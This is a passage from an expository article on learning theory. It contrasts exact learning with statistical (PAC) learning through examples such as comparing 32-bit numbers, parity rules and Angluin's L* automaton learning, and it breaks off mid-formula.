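# Exact learning and statistical learning: why good average performance does not guarantee that a rule is followed on every input

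## Two standards for having learned a rule

Exact learning and statistical learning are two standards for judging a program that has learned from examples. Statistical learning measures how often the program errs on inputs drawn at random from some source. Exact learning requires the correct output on every input that has one. A program can therefore meet the statistical standard and still fail the exact one.

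*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that learns to compare numbers. Each training example is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), each written with m binary digits, and a label that is 1 if a is at least as large as b and 0 if it is smaller. Suppose the program instead learns to output 1 only when a is strictly larger than b, so it is wrong only when the two are equal. For each value of a, exactly one of the 2^m possible values of b equals it, so a random pair is equal with probability 2^−m. With m = 32, a common size for integers in computers, that is about one pair in 4.3 billion. A tester who tried a million random pairs would have roughly one chance in 4,300 of finding a mistake.

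The program is nevertheless wrong on all of the about 4.3 billion equal pairs. If a shop used it to decide whether a gift card covers a purchase, it would reject every card whose balance exactly matched the price. Such purchases are not rare, even though equal pairs are rare among randomly chosen pairs.

### The two criteria as formulas

An input here is a pair (a, b). It is *well-formed* if the rule applies to it, as it does to any pair of m-bit numbers. The *rule*, or target function, is the function f* that gives the correct output for every well-formed input. A *distribution* D assigns a probability to each input; the uniform distribution gives all 2^(2m) pairs the same probability. In an *independent sample* from D, each input is drawn from D regardless of the others, like repeated rolls of a die.

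The learner receives such a sample with the correct outputs attached and picks a function h from its *hypothesis class*, the set of functions in which it has to find the rule. Linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, are about the simplest class in machine learning, yet they include both the rule and its near-miss. If each binary digit of a is weighted by its place value, and each digit of b by the negative of its place value, the weighted sum is a − b. Then a is at least as large as b when the sum is at least 0, and strictly larger when the sum is at least ½, because a − b is a whole number. The two functions therefore differ only in the threshold. The inputs on which two functions give different outputs make up their *disagreement region*, which in this case is the set of equal pairs.

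A *loss* ℓ(h, x) puts a number on how badly h does on input x. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 if h(x) differs from f*(x) and 0 if they agree. Statistical learning tries to make the expected loss small:

$$L_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(h,x)]$$

Exact learning replaces the average with a supremum, which for finitely many inputs is just the largest value:

$$L^*(h) = \sup_{x}\ \ell(h,x)$$

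Under the zero-one loss, the expected loss is the probability of an error on an input drawn from D. The exact loss is 0 if h is the rule and 1 if h fails on any input. The strict comparison has an expected loss of 2^−m under the uniform distribution and an exact loss of 1. A learned function that, like this one, does well on the training distribution but badly on some well-formed inputs is a *statistical shortcut*.

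The exact loss is also the worst expected loss that any distribution can produce. György and colleagues state this without proof, but two lines suffice:

- For any D, the expected loss is an average of numbers that never exceed L\*(h), so sup_D L_D(h) ≤ L\*(h).
- For any input x, the distribution that always produces x has expected loss ℓ(h, x), so sup_D L_D(h) ≥ sup_x ℓ(h, x) = L\*(h).

Exactness therefore requires good performance under every possible distribution of inputs, including one that repeats a single awkward input forever. Good results under five distributions, or on fifty benchmarks, do not limit the loss under the next one. However, if D gives every well-formed input some positive probability and the expected loss is exactly zero, then h is right on every well-formed input. A tiny expected loss does not guarantee this, and a random sample of test results can rarely distinguish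 a tiny loss from zero.

György and colleagues give a somewhat wider definition than the one above. It allows the correct output to be random given the input, in which case the loss averages over outputs while the supremum still runs over inputs. It also allows losses other than zero-one, so for a rule with real-valued outputs the exact loss measures the largest error anywhere in the domain. They do not think the extra generality changes much, and the zero-one version is enough for most of what follows.

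### What PAC learning promises

The best-known guarantee in statistical learning goes by the name of *PAC learning*, for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives n independent examples from D and outputs a function h. Someone has fixed two small numbers beforehand, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The learner is a PAC learner for a hypothesis class if, for every rule in the class and every distribution D,

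$$\Pr\,[\,L_D(h) \le \varepsilon\,] \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

once n is large enough. "Approximately" refers to ε, the share of inputs on which h may be wrong. "Probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample. Definitions of efficient PAC learning add that the examples and computing time must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. His *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) used a one-sided version for yes-or-no rules, in which the learned program must never answer yes when the right answer is no, but may wrongly answer no in a small fraction of the cases where the right answer is yes. The strict comparison does very well by this criterion. It never reports that a is at least as large as b when it is not. If all pairs where the right answer is yes are equally likely, it wrongly answers no on 2 in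 every 2^m + 1 of them, or about one in two billion for 32-bit numbers.

PAC guarantees are often called "distribution-free" because they hold for any distribution D, provided that the training examples and the inputs on which the error is measured both come from D. The term can be misread to mean that a PAC learner, once trained, will do well on inputs from any distribution.

The strict comparison errs at least half the time under a distribution E in which half of the pairs are equal, so a PAC learner that trains on enough examples from E, with ε set at 1%, will almost certainly output something better. A learner that trains on uniformly random pairs and is then tested on inputs from E has no such guarantee. Exact learning requires a single function h, learned once, with zero loss under every distribution, including E. Setting ε below 2^−m would rule out the strict comparison even with uniform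 training data, but the number of examples needed then becomes the obstacle, as the theorems on random examples make precise.

### Training a language model

The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained to optimize averages. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, throughout a very large body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the average loss over a batch of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's average score over a collection of prompts. The model produces answers to the prompts, the answers are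 scored using human preferences or an automatic check of the final answer, and further adjustments to the weights make highly rated answers more probable.

In both stages, training minimizes an expected loss over D, the mixture of texts or prompts that the developers assembled. The objective gives no special weight to the worst input, so a prompt that makes up a millionth of the collection gets a millionth of the weight, however obvious the mistake on it.

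Developers do test for more than the training average. György and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which a new benchmark exposes poor behavior and developers add data of that kind, retrain, and test again. They interpret this cycle as a sign that developers want a low exact loss but keep optimizing an expected one. The cycle could also make sense for developers who would accept a low average loss but do not yet know the distribution of their users' inputs. Their point about general-purpose systems is harder to dispute. The developer of such a system has no access to the distribution of future inputs, and a guarantee about one known distribution does not cover an unknown one.

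### Tasks with a rule and tasks without one

The exact loss makes sense only when every input has a definite correct output, as in arithmetic, checking a formal proof, solving a system of linear equations, or deciding whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Many tasks in commerce and administration also qualify, such as calculating an insurance payout from the terms of a policy or a shipping charge from a table of weights and zones. A customer whose parcel has an unusual combination of weight and destination should still be charged the amount in the table, even if the company rarely ships such parcels.

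By contrast, no one can write down a function from pixels to "cat" and check a program against it; the labels that people attach to pictures determine what counts as correct. A blurred shape, or a drawing halfway between a cat and a fox, may have no correct label, and a supremum over all possible images would include many such cases. Valiant had skills like image recognition in mind when he set out his theory. His example was recognizing familiar objects such as tables, which people learn to do without being able to state the algorithm they use, and he thought it would be especially significant if machines could learn such skills. For such tasks, an average over typical inputs is close to the only standard available, which is also why György and colleagues exclude image and speech recognition from their demand.

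Many practical tasks mix the two. If a customer describes a parcel in an email and asks what it will cost to send, the tariff determines the charge once the weight and destination are known, but extracting those details requires understanding language, for which there is no complete rulebook. The need to understand language is the main reason to want a learned system for a task that has a rule, since a few lines of ordinary code could apply the tariff itself. György and colleagues concede that problems in natural language are rarely fully specified. They do not regard this as fundamental, because they argue that nobody disputes the right answer once an input is specific enough. It remains unclear how much everyday language is that specific, and the size of the set of "well-formed inputs" depends on it.

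### Where the two standards come from

The oldest formal model requires the learner to identify a set exactly. E. Mark Gold proposed it in a 1964 report and developed it in a 1967 journal article, under the name language identification in the limit. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), a set of Berkeley course notes, presents it as a game. A teacher chooses a set and reveals its members one at a time, so that every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses the whole set. After seeing 6, 18 and 60, the learner might guess the multiples of 6. If 14 then appears, it has to change its guess, perhaps to the even numbers. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Nobody tells the learner when it has reached that point, and the model sets no limit on time or data.

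Gold proved that even under this generous standard, no learner can succeed on a class that contains every finite set of strings over some alphabet and at least one infinite set. If the learner settles on the infinite set when the teacher has a finite part of it in mind, no example will ever contradict the guess. According to Shafer, a successor model needed probability, so that the continued absence of some kind of example could count as evidence, and an account of time, memory and data.

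Valiant noted that an arbitrary set of polynomially many positive examples cannot be relied on to identify even a single monomial, a rule that requires only that certain conditions all hold. PAC learning takes a probabilistic view and allows a small error instead of requiring exactness, which made whole classes of logical rules learnable in reasonable time.

Four years later, Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) defined both standards. A method identifies a set exactly if it always halts and names that set. Unlike Gold's learner, it has only one guess. The paper defines the PAC criterion for learners that see random examples. Its exact learners instead put questions to a teacher who knows the rule.

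In June 2025, György and three colleagues at Google DeepMind applied Angluin's criterion to modern AI in a position paper. They argue that learning-based systems will reason deductively in a reliable way only if researchers stop optimizing average performance on reasoning problems and aim for correctness on every well-formed input. They propose the criterion as a more precise replacement for "systematicity", a capacity that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that minds have and neural networks cannot achieve. György and colleagues think exact learning is both possible for networks and essential, and they attribute the problem to the objective of optimizing average performance. They concede that practical systems may not strictly need to succeed in every novel situation. They recommend aiming for this anyway, partly because a designer who aims for no errors does not have to decide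 which errors are acceptable.

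## Theorems about learning from random examples

A learner that sees only random examples can tell two candidate rules apart only if at least one example is an input on which they disagree. When such inputs are rare, the learner may see billions of examples before encountering one, and until then no algorithm can determine from the examples which rule is correct. György and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the number of examples that exact learning needs.

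### A lower bound for every learner

Let h and h′ be two functions in the hypothesis class, and let p be the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D. The learner receives n independent examples, either all labeled by h or all labeled by h′.

1. A single example misses the disagreement region with probability 1 − p, so all n examples miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. If they all miss it, every example has the same label whether the rule is h or h′. The learner then receives identical data in the two cases and outputs the same function. One function cannot equal both h and h′, so the learner fails in at least one of the cases.
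3. The probability of failing when the rule is h and the probability of failing when it is h′ therefore add up to at least (1 − p)^n. The larger of them is at least half of that.
4. For any p between 0 and 1, (1 − p)^n is at least 1 − np. If n is smaller than 1/(2p), then 1 − np is greater than ½, and the larger failure probability is greater than ¼.

In symbols, if n < 1/(2p),

$$\max\{\Pr[\text{fail on } h],\ \Pr[\text{fail on } h']\}\ \ge\ \tfrac12(1-p)^n\ \ge\ \tfrac12(1-np)\ >\ \tfrac14$$

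The bound is strongest for the two functions in the class that disagree least often. Theorem 3.2 of György and colleagues is the result for this pair. Let p be the smallest probability that two different functions in the class disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every learner fails with probability at least ¼ on at least one function in the class. A learner fails if it outputs anything other than the exact rule, however good its average performance.

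The proof makes no assumption about the learner's computing power or the size of its model. It also covers learners that make random choices, such as a neural network with random initial weights, because step 2 holds for each possible outcome of those choices.

For a class of two functions, the quantity in step 3 cannot be improved. A learner that outputs whichever function fits the data, and flips a fair coin if both do, fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)^n, whichever function is the correct one.

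Prior knowledge can get around the bound. A designer who has good reason to expect h can build a learner that outputs h whenever the data are consistent with it. If the designer is right, the learner succeeds, but it has not learned h from the examples, because it would have output h with no data at all.

### The comparison rule with 32-bit numbers

The two candidates in the comparison example, "at least as large" and "strictly larger", disagree only on equal pairs. For uniformly random 32-bit numbers, p is 2^−32, so the lower bound is 2^31, or about 2.1 billion examples. György and colleagues give 2^m when discussing this example, which is twice what their theorem yields. Even after 4.3 billion examples, there is a 37% chance that the learner has seen no equal pairs. A learner needs about 16.8 billion examples to push the failure probability below 1% whichever rule is correct.

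Testing the finished program on random inputs has the same problem. The wrong comparison passes a test of a million random pairs about 99.98% of the time, and a test of a billion about 79% of the time.

A low average error is far cheaper. György and colleagues cite the classical PAC bound for linear classifiers, which applies to any classifier that fits all n training examples. If the inputs have d components, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

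$$L_D(h) = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(n/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

where the O hides a constant. The bound holds for every distribution D and every linear rule, and it does not depend on how many possible inputs there are.

A particular function whose expected loss exceeds ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most 2^(d²) different linear classifiers on d binary digits, so the chance that any classifier with expected loss above ε fits all the data is less than 2^(d²) · e^(−εn). For two 32-bit numbers, d = 64, and with ε = 1% this chance drops below 1% once n reaches about 284,000. So about 284,000 random examples are enough to be 99% sure of an average accuracy of 99%. Learning the rule exactly takes more than 7,000 times as many, even for a learner that knows the rule is one of just two functions.

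The two results are compatible because the PAC bound shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. Halving the permitted error requires roughly twice as many examples, and reducing it from 1 to 2^−32 takes about 32 halvings. György and colleagues acknowledge that readers may question whether such bounds are relevant to neural networks. They still expect networks' average performance to improve polynomially with the amount of data, as studies of scaling laws (measured relations between a network's error and the amount of data, computation and parameters) indicate.

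### Full coverage is not enough

The uniform distribution covers every pair of numbers, but any sample of practical size probably leaves some out. The labels are also well balanced, since both comparisons output 1 on about half of all pairs. The failure here therefore cannot be explained by gaps in the training distribution, which developers often blame when a trained system fails on some kind of input.

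György and colleagues first make the point with a more extreme case, their Proposition 3.1. The inputs are strings of d binary digits. One candidate outputs 1 on the all-zero string and 0 on everything else, and the other always outputs 0. For example, a learner might have to work out from random readings of a hundred sensors whether an alarm sounds when they all read zero or never sounds. The candidates differ on a single input, so p is 2^−d, and with d = 100 the lower bound is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29 examples. Yet the PAC bound guarantees an average loss below 1/d after a number of examples that grows only like d², up to logarithmic factors, and always answering 0 is enough to achieve that loss.

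György and colleagues call this example "perhaps unsatisfactory" because the learner sees only one kind of label for an extremely long time, so its failure is no surprise. They then turn to the comparison rule, where both labels are common.

The comparison rule has neighbors that differ from it on a single input too. Take the linear classifier for "at least", whose weighted sum is a − b. Now add 0.01 to the weight of each digit of a, and raise the threshold from 0 to 0.005:

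- If a is larger than b, the weighted sum is at least 1, and the output is 1.
- If a is smaller than b, the sum is at most −1 + 0.32, and the output is 0.
- If a and b are equal and not zero, the sum is at least 0.01, and the output is still 1.
- If a and b are both zero, the sum is 0, which is below the threshold, and the output is 0.

This classifier is wrong on one of the 2^64 possible pairs. A learner that has to allow for every linear classifier, not just the two comparisons, therefore needs at least 2^63 examples (about 9 × 10^18), which is half the number of possible inputs.

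A different training distribution helps in some cases. If the only candidates are the two comparisons and half of the training pairs are equal, then seven examples include an equal pair with a probability of over 99%. But for the class of all linear classifiers on d binary digits, no distribution gives a better lower bound than the uniform one. For each input v, some linear classifier outputs 1 only on v, so it differs from the always-0 function only on v. Under any distribution, at least one of the 2^d inputs has a probability of 2^−d or less, so p is at most 2^−d. This argument does not apply to a teacher who knows the rule and picks examples to suit it, because the training data then depend on the rule.

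These results can't be used to estimate how much text a language model needs to learn to compare numbers. Nobody trains language models on uniformly random pairs, and people who write about prices or football scores probably mention ties far more often than ties would occur by chance. The theorem still applies to such data, but p must be measured under the distribution of the text, which is unknown.

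### Learners that have no preference

Theorem 3.2 guarantees that a learner fails on one of two rules, but that could be the rule nobody needs. György and colleagues regard this as a weakness because in practice a developer wants one learner to succeed on one task. They therefore prove Theorem 3.3, which is about a specific rule and learners with certain symmetries.

Suppose every training example is changed in the same way, for instance by reversing the digits of each input. A learner is *symmetric* under this change if the function it learns from the changed examples treats each changed input as the function it learns from the original examples treats the original input. If the learner starts from random weights, the match must hold for the probabilities of the functions it might learn.

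For the comparison rule, the useful change is to swap the two numbers and flip the label. The example (7, 4) with label 1 becomes (4, 7) with label 0, and the example (5, 5) with label 1 becomes (5, 5) with label 0. Data that followed "at least" now follow "strictly larger". In symbols, where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

$$1-\mathbf{1}[\,b\ge a\,] \;=\; \mathbf{1}[\,a>b\,]$$

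Under the uniform distribution, the changed data set is as likely as the original. A symmetric learner outputs "at least" on the original data precisely when it outputs "strictly larger" on the changed data, so it fails on the two rules with the same probability. By Theorem 3.2, with fewer than 2^31 examples, at least one of these probabilities is ¼ or more. Since they are equal, the learner fails on the "at least" rule with probability at least ¼, even if it never has to learn the other rule.

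Many common learners have the required symmetries. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, so the order of the inputs does not matter at initialization. Swapping the two numbers only moves digits to other positions, so it makes no difference when the network is trained by gradient descent. Flipping the labels also makes no difference if reversing the signs of all the random initial weights in the last layer leaves their probability distribution unchanged.

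Transformers, the networks used in language models, distinguish positions. György and colleagues state that a similar result holds for transformers because these networks start out treating all tokens alike, but they do not give the derivation. One way to derive it is to swap all 0s and 1s. This turns each number a into 2^m − 1 − a, which reverses the order of any two unequal numbers and leaves equal numbers equal. Combined with flipping the label, the swap again turns "at least" into "strictly larger".

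The theorem needs a small correction. György and colleagues state the lower bound as 1/(2q), where q is the smallest probability (strictly, the infimum) that the rule h and a transformed version gh give different outputs. They consider every transformation g in the symmetry group except the identity, which changes nothing. But other transformations may also leave h unchanged. For example, if h outputs 1 whenever an odd number of digits are 1, reordering the digits never changes its output. Then q is 0 and the bound is infinite, which would mean that a symmetric learner could never reliably learn the rule, however much data it had.

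That is false. A learner that memorizes the labels it has seen and guesses at random elsewhere is symmetric under reordering, and it follows the rule on every input after it has seen them all. The minimum should include only transformations for which gh differs from h. The proof supports this version because it relies on Theorem 3.2, which compares distinct functions. If every transformation leaves h unchanged, the argument gives no bound. The comparison example is unaffected because swapping the numbers and flipping the label changes the rule.

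György and colleagues see the theorem as a precise form of one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments, that general-purpose learners without built-in structure are bound to fail at systematic generalization. The theorem applies to any symmetric learner, whereas the original argument covered only neural networks. It relies on symmetries that a network has when it starts from random weights. A language model already trained on large amounts of text represents 0 and 1 differently and may well have learned what "at least" means for ties, so the theorem does not bound the number of further examples the model needs.

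### When a low average does imply exactness

If a function h is wrong on even one input x, its expected loss is at least D(x), the probability of that input. So if the expected loss is smaller than the probability of the rarest input D can produce, it must be zero, and h must be right on every input with nonzero probability. For uniformly random pairs of 32-bit numbers, the loss would have to be below 2^−64. PAC learning allows an ε this small in principle, but the number of examples its guarantee requires grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

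The results differ if one counts a learner's mistakes instead of its examples. In *PAC = PAExact and other Equivalent Models in Learning*, Bshouty and Gavinsky study a learner that repeatedly proposes a function and, if the function has errors, receives one of the inputs on which it is wrong, chosen at random with probabilities determined by D. The learner then revises its function. Bshouty and Gavinsky prove that under the uniform distribution on strings of n binary digits, any class that is PAC-learnable in polynomial time is exactly learnable after n^5 · max(n, w) mistakes, where w is the complexity of the PAC learner at a constant error level.

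This does not contradict Theorem 3.2. A learner that proposes the strict comparison would receive an equal pair as its next example, whereas with random inputs it would wait an average of 4.3 billion draws for one. Even if there are few mistakes, the gaps between them can be enormous. "Few" also describes only how the number of mistakes grows with n, and for n = 64 the formula gives at least 69 billion.

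Bshouty and Gavinsky's theorem also assumes that every input D can produce has a probability of at least 2^−k, where k grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Without this limit on rarity, PAC learning and exact learning are not equivalent, even when the learner is shown its own errors. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon showed this in *Exploring Learnability Between Exact and PAC* (2002), under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

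Owshanko and Gavinsky later proved in *PExact = Exact Learning* that if a learner must handle every distribution, randomly drawn errors are no easier to learn from than errors picked by a malicious opponent. This is partly because a distribution can make some inputs so much more likely than others that the errors almost always arrive in a particular order, even an unhelpful one.

A more practical way to learn a rule exactly is to use a hypothesis class whose members are far apart. Suppose the class contains the rule, and any two functions in it disagree with probability at least p. Every function other than the rule then has an expected loss of at least p, so if the learner picks one with an expected loss below p, it has found the rule.

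Parity rules are the classic example. A parity rule on 20 binary digits selects some of the 20 positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the digits there are 1. There are 2^20 such rules, about a million, because each choice of positions gives a different rule. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. This is because at least one position is used by only one of the two rules, so flipping the digit there changes that rule's output but not the other's. If we pair the inputs that differ only in that digit, the rules agree on one input in each pair and disagree on the other.

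A learner that can output only parity rules therefore has an average error of either 50% or zero under the uniform distribution. If the measured error is clearly below 50%, the learner has found the rule.

Thirty random examples are almost always enough to identify a parity function on 20-bit inputs. A wrong parity agrees with the right one on all 30 examples with probability 2^−30. There are fewer than 2^20 wrong parities, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than 2^−10. With probability above 99.9%, only the correct parity fits, even though the learner has seen just 30 of about a million possible inputs.

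The learner does not have to try out a million rules to find it. Let s₁, …, s₂₀ be unknowns, with sᵢ = 1 if the rule uses position i and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives a linear equation in which only odd and even matter. With three digits, for instance, the examples could be 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0 \pmod 2$$

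Subtracting the first equation from the last leaves s₃ = 1, since −1 and 1 are both odd. The middle equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the rule uses the first and third positions. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving simultaneous equations. A computer can do it for 20 unknowns almost instantly.

A class of a million functions thus needs about 30 examples, while a class of two needs billions. What makes the difference is how far apart the closest members are. The size of the class plays a smaller part, through a logarithm. A wrong function in a class H fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − p)^n, and there are fewer than |H| wrong functions. Any learner that outputs a member of H consistent with the data is therefore exact with probability at least 1 − δ once

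$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

György and colleagues refer to an elementary upper bound of this kind, which matches their lower bound up to a factor of order log |H|. The numbers below are for uniformly random inputs and δ = 1%.

| Hypothesis class | Smallest disagreement p | Lower bound 1/(2p) | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least" and "strictly larger" for 32-bit numbers | 2^−32 | 2.1 billion | 23 billion |
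| All linear classifiers on 64 binary digits | 2^−64 | 9 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Parity rules on 20 binary digits | ½ | 1 | 37 |

For parities, the lower bound of 1 is much too weak. Each label carries one bit of information, and identifying one rule among 2^20 takes 20 bits, so no learner can do it reliably with fewer than 20 examples. The logarithmic factor is therefore necessary in this case, whereas the two comparisons show that billions of examples can be needed even when log |H| is tiny.

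The good news about parities depends on a learner that considers nothing else. A large enough neural network can also represent a function that agrees with a parity on every input but one. For such a learner, an average error of one in a million no longer implies exactness, even though the rule is the same. (Gradient descent also has difficulty finding parities in the first place, for reasons that concern how it searches and not how much information the examples contain.)

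### When the inputs change after training

The theorems so far are about learning a rule exactly. If the inputs after training come from a different distribution, even good average performance may be impossible. Researchers call this problem *domain adaptation*. The learner receives labeled examples from a source distribution and unlabeled inputs from a target distribution, and is judged by its average error on the target distribution. Researchers often assume *covariate shift*, which means that the correct label for any given input is the same under both distributions. Any task with a fixed rule satisfies this assumption.

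In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that the assumption does not guarantee low error on the target. One construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source produces only odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target produces only even-numbered ones. The even-numbered points all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner's data look the same either way. The target error rates of any function the learner outputs add up to 100% across the two labelings, so the function is wrong at least half the time under one of them. The argument is the same as for Theorem 3.2, but the conclusion is harsher because the learner does no better than a coin toss on average, however much data it has.

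If the even-numbered points have label 1, the labels alternate along the line, and no function that switches its output only once does well on both source and target. If the learner's hypothesis class contains the true rule, that rule has zero error on both. Ben-David and colleagues show that having a function with low error on both is not sufficient either, unless the two distributions are also similar. They define the distance between the distributions as twice the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any region where two functions in the class disagree. By an earlier theorem that they cite, a function's error can change between source and target by at most this distance plus λ, the lowest total of source and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

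For the two comparisons, λ is 0. The distance between the uniform distribution over pairs and one in which half of the pairs are equal is about 1, because the probability of an equal pair rises from almost 0 to ½. The guarantee is then uninformative, since an error rate can never rise by more than 1. The strict comparison's actual error rises from about one in 4.3 billion to ½.

These are worst-case results, so the rule can be chosen to be one that the given learner handles badly. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead averages a learner's target error over a probability distribution on sources, targets and rules, so the result depends on which combinations are likely.

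Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a more favorable case, in which a small class contains the target rule and the source and target distributions are closely related. Even then, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabeled inputs from the target distribution, which are often much cheaper to obtain than labels. This helps a developer who can collect inputs from actual users, but it is less useful to one who wants correctness under every distribution, because there is then no single target distribution to collect inputs from.

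## Theorems about learners that ask questions or are taught

A learner that chooses its own examples can ask about a rare input instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. To find out whether the rule is "at least as large" or "strictly larger", it can ask for the correct output on the pair (5, 5), which is 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. This one question distinguishes the two rules, which 2 billion random examples may fail to do. A *membership query* asks for the correct output on a single input. The name comes from treating a yes-or-no rule as the set of inputs on which the output is 1.

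With more candidates, the learner needs more questions, but often not many more. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders at or above a threshold, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. A learner can ask whether a $512 order is delivered free, which rules out half of the possible thresholds whatever the answer, and then keep halving the remaining range. It identifies the threshold in ten queries. A learner that sees uniformly random orders can be certain only after seeing both the threshold value and the value one dollar below it. Seeing one of these values takes 512 draws on average, and seeing the other takes another 1,024, for a total of 1,536.

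For some rules, membership queries are nearly useless. One example is a lock that opens for a single code of n binary digits. Trying a wrong code eliminates only that code. Angluin shows that an opponent who has not chosen a code in advance can keep answering "no" until one code is left, which forces the learner to make 2^n − 1 queries. For a 20-digit code, that is 1,048,575 queries.

### Proposing a whole rule

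In Angluin's model of exact learning, the learner can also make an *equivalence query*, in which it proposes a complete function and asks whether that function is the rule. The teacher either says yes or returns a *counterexample*, an input on which the proposed function is wrong. The learner must succeed even if the teacher picks the least helpful counterexample.

The learner can find the lock's code with one equivalence query by proposing that the lock never opens, because the only possible counterexample is the code. This works only if the learner may propose a function that is not a candidate. If every proposal has to be a lock with one code, the teacher can answer each wrong proposal with the proposed code, which does not open the lock, and the learner again needs up to 2^n − 1 queries.

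A learner that may propose any function can use a majority vote. It keeps a list of all candidates that fit the answers so far and proposes the function whose output on each input is the one most candidates give. Every counterexample eliminates at least half of the list, so with N candidates the learner needs at most log₂ N queries. There are at most 2^4,096 linear classifiers on 64 binary digits, so 4,096 queries are enough to identify any of them, whereas doing so from random examples would take at least 9 × 10^18 examples.

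No computer could keep such a list, and Angluin considers the direct method infeasible for most classes, but she gives shortcuts for a few. Suppose an insurer pays a claim only if certain conditions all hold, and each condition is a "yes" or a "no" to one of 20 questions on a form. The learner's first proposal requires both a "yes" and a "no" to every question, so it rejects every claim. Each counterexample is a claim that the insurer pays and the proposal rejects, and the learner deletes every requirement that the claim fails to meet. The first counterexample removes 20 of the 40 requirements and each later one removes at least one, so the learner receives at most 21. Angluin shows that this learner makes the same proposals as the majority vote without counting any votes.

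### Learning an automaton with L*

A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. A table gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and the final state determines the output. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin proved that a learner with both kinds of query can exactly identify any rule that a finite automaton can compute. Her algorithm, L\*, has no access to the states, so it infers them from differences in outputs. If two inputs give different outputs when the same symbols are added to the end of both, they must have led to different states.

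For example, a café might stamp a customer's card for each coffee and replace the card with a blank one after the third stamp. The input is a customer's purchase history, with 1 for a coffee and 0 for anything else. The output is 1 if the card is now blank. The automaton has three states, for zero, one and two stamps.

L\* records the answers it receives in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a history, each column for a continuation, and each entry gives the correct output for that history followed by that continuation. The learner treats histories with identical rows as the same state. Before the learner makes a proposal, the table must meet two conditions, which the lecture notes *CS 4510* call closedness and consistency.

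1. The learner asks about the empty history, 0 and 1. The outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The history 1 has a new kind of row, so the learner adds it as a second state and asks about 10 and 11. Both give 0.
2. The table is now closed, because one more purchase from either state leads to a row that the table already has. The learner proposes an automaton with two states, in which the card is blank until the first coffee and never again.
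3. The teacher returns the counterexample 111, since the third coffee brings a blank card.
4. The learner adds 11 and 111 to its list of histories. The rows for 1 and 11 are identical, but after one more coffee the outputs differ. That makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds a column for "one more coffee".

| Purchases so far | Output now | Output after one more coffee |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
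| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last rows match, so there are three states. Adding some other purchase to the end of a history, as in 110, does not change its row. The learner proposes the three-state automaton, and the teacher says yes. The learner has identified the rule for purchase histories of any length, using thirteen membership queries and two equivalence queries.

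If the café gave a blank card after every second coffee, the automaton would have two states, and its current output would show which one it is in. The learner's first proposal would then be right, so it would not need a counterexample. In larger automata, each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, so the learner never makes more proposals than the rule has states.

L\* relies on both membership and equivalence queries. The lock with an n-digit code is a finite automaton with only n + 2 states, but opening it with membership queries alone may take 2^n − 1 attempts. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no algorithm can identify every finite automaton in polynomial time with equivalence queries alone.

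### Counting mistakes

A teacher has to judge a whole function to answer an equivalence query. In Nick Littlestone's *mistake-bound* model (1988), someone only has to correct individual answers. The learner receives inputs one at a time, in an order that an opponent chooses, and predicts each output before finding out the correct one. Its mistake bound is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make on a sequence of any length.

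Angluin reports that Littlestone found ways to convert learners between the two models:

- A learner designed for equivalence queries can use its current proposal to make predictions. Each wrong prediction serves as a counterexample, so it makes no more mistakes than the number of counterexamples it would need.
- A learner with a mistake bound of M can propose its current way of predicting as the rule. Each counterexample is an input on which it would have made a mistake, so it receives at most M of them.

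The learner in the insurance example therefore makes at most 21 mistakes, even on a billion claims. But a mistake bound does not limit when the last mistake comes, whereas with equivalence queries the final "yes" confirms that no mistakes remain.

### Replacing the teacher with random tests

Angluin thinks it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries even from an expert in the subject. As a practical substitute, she suggests testing each proposal on random examples. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws up to

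$$q_i=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

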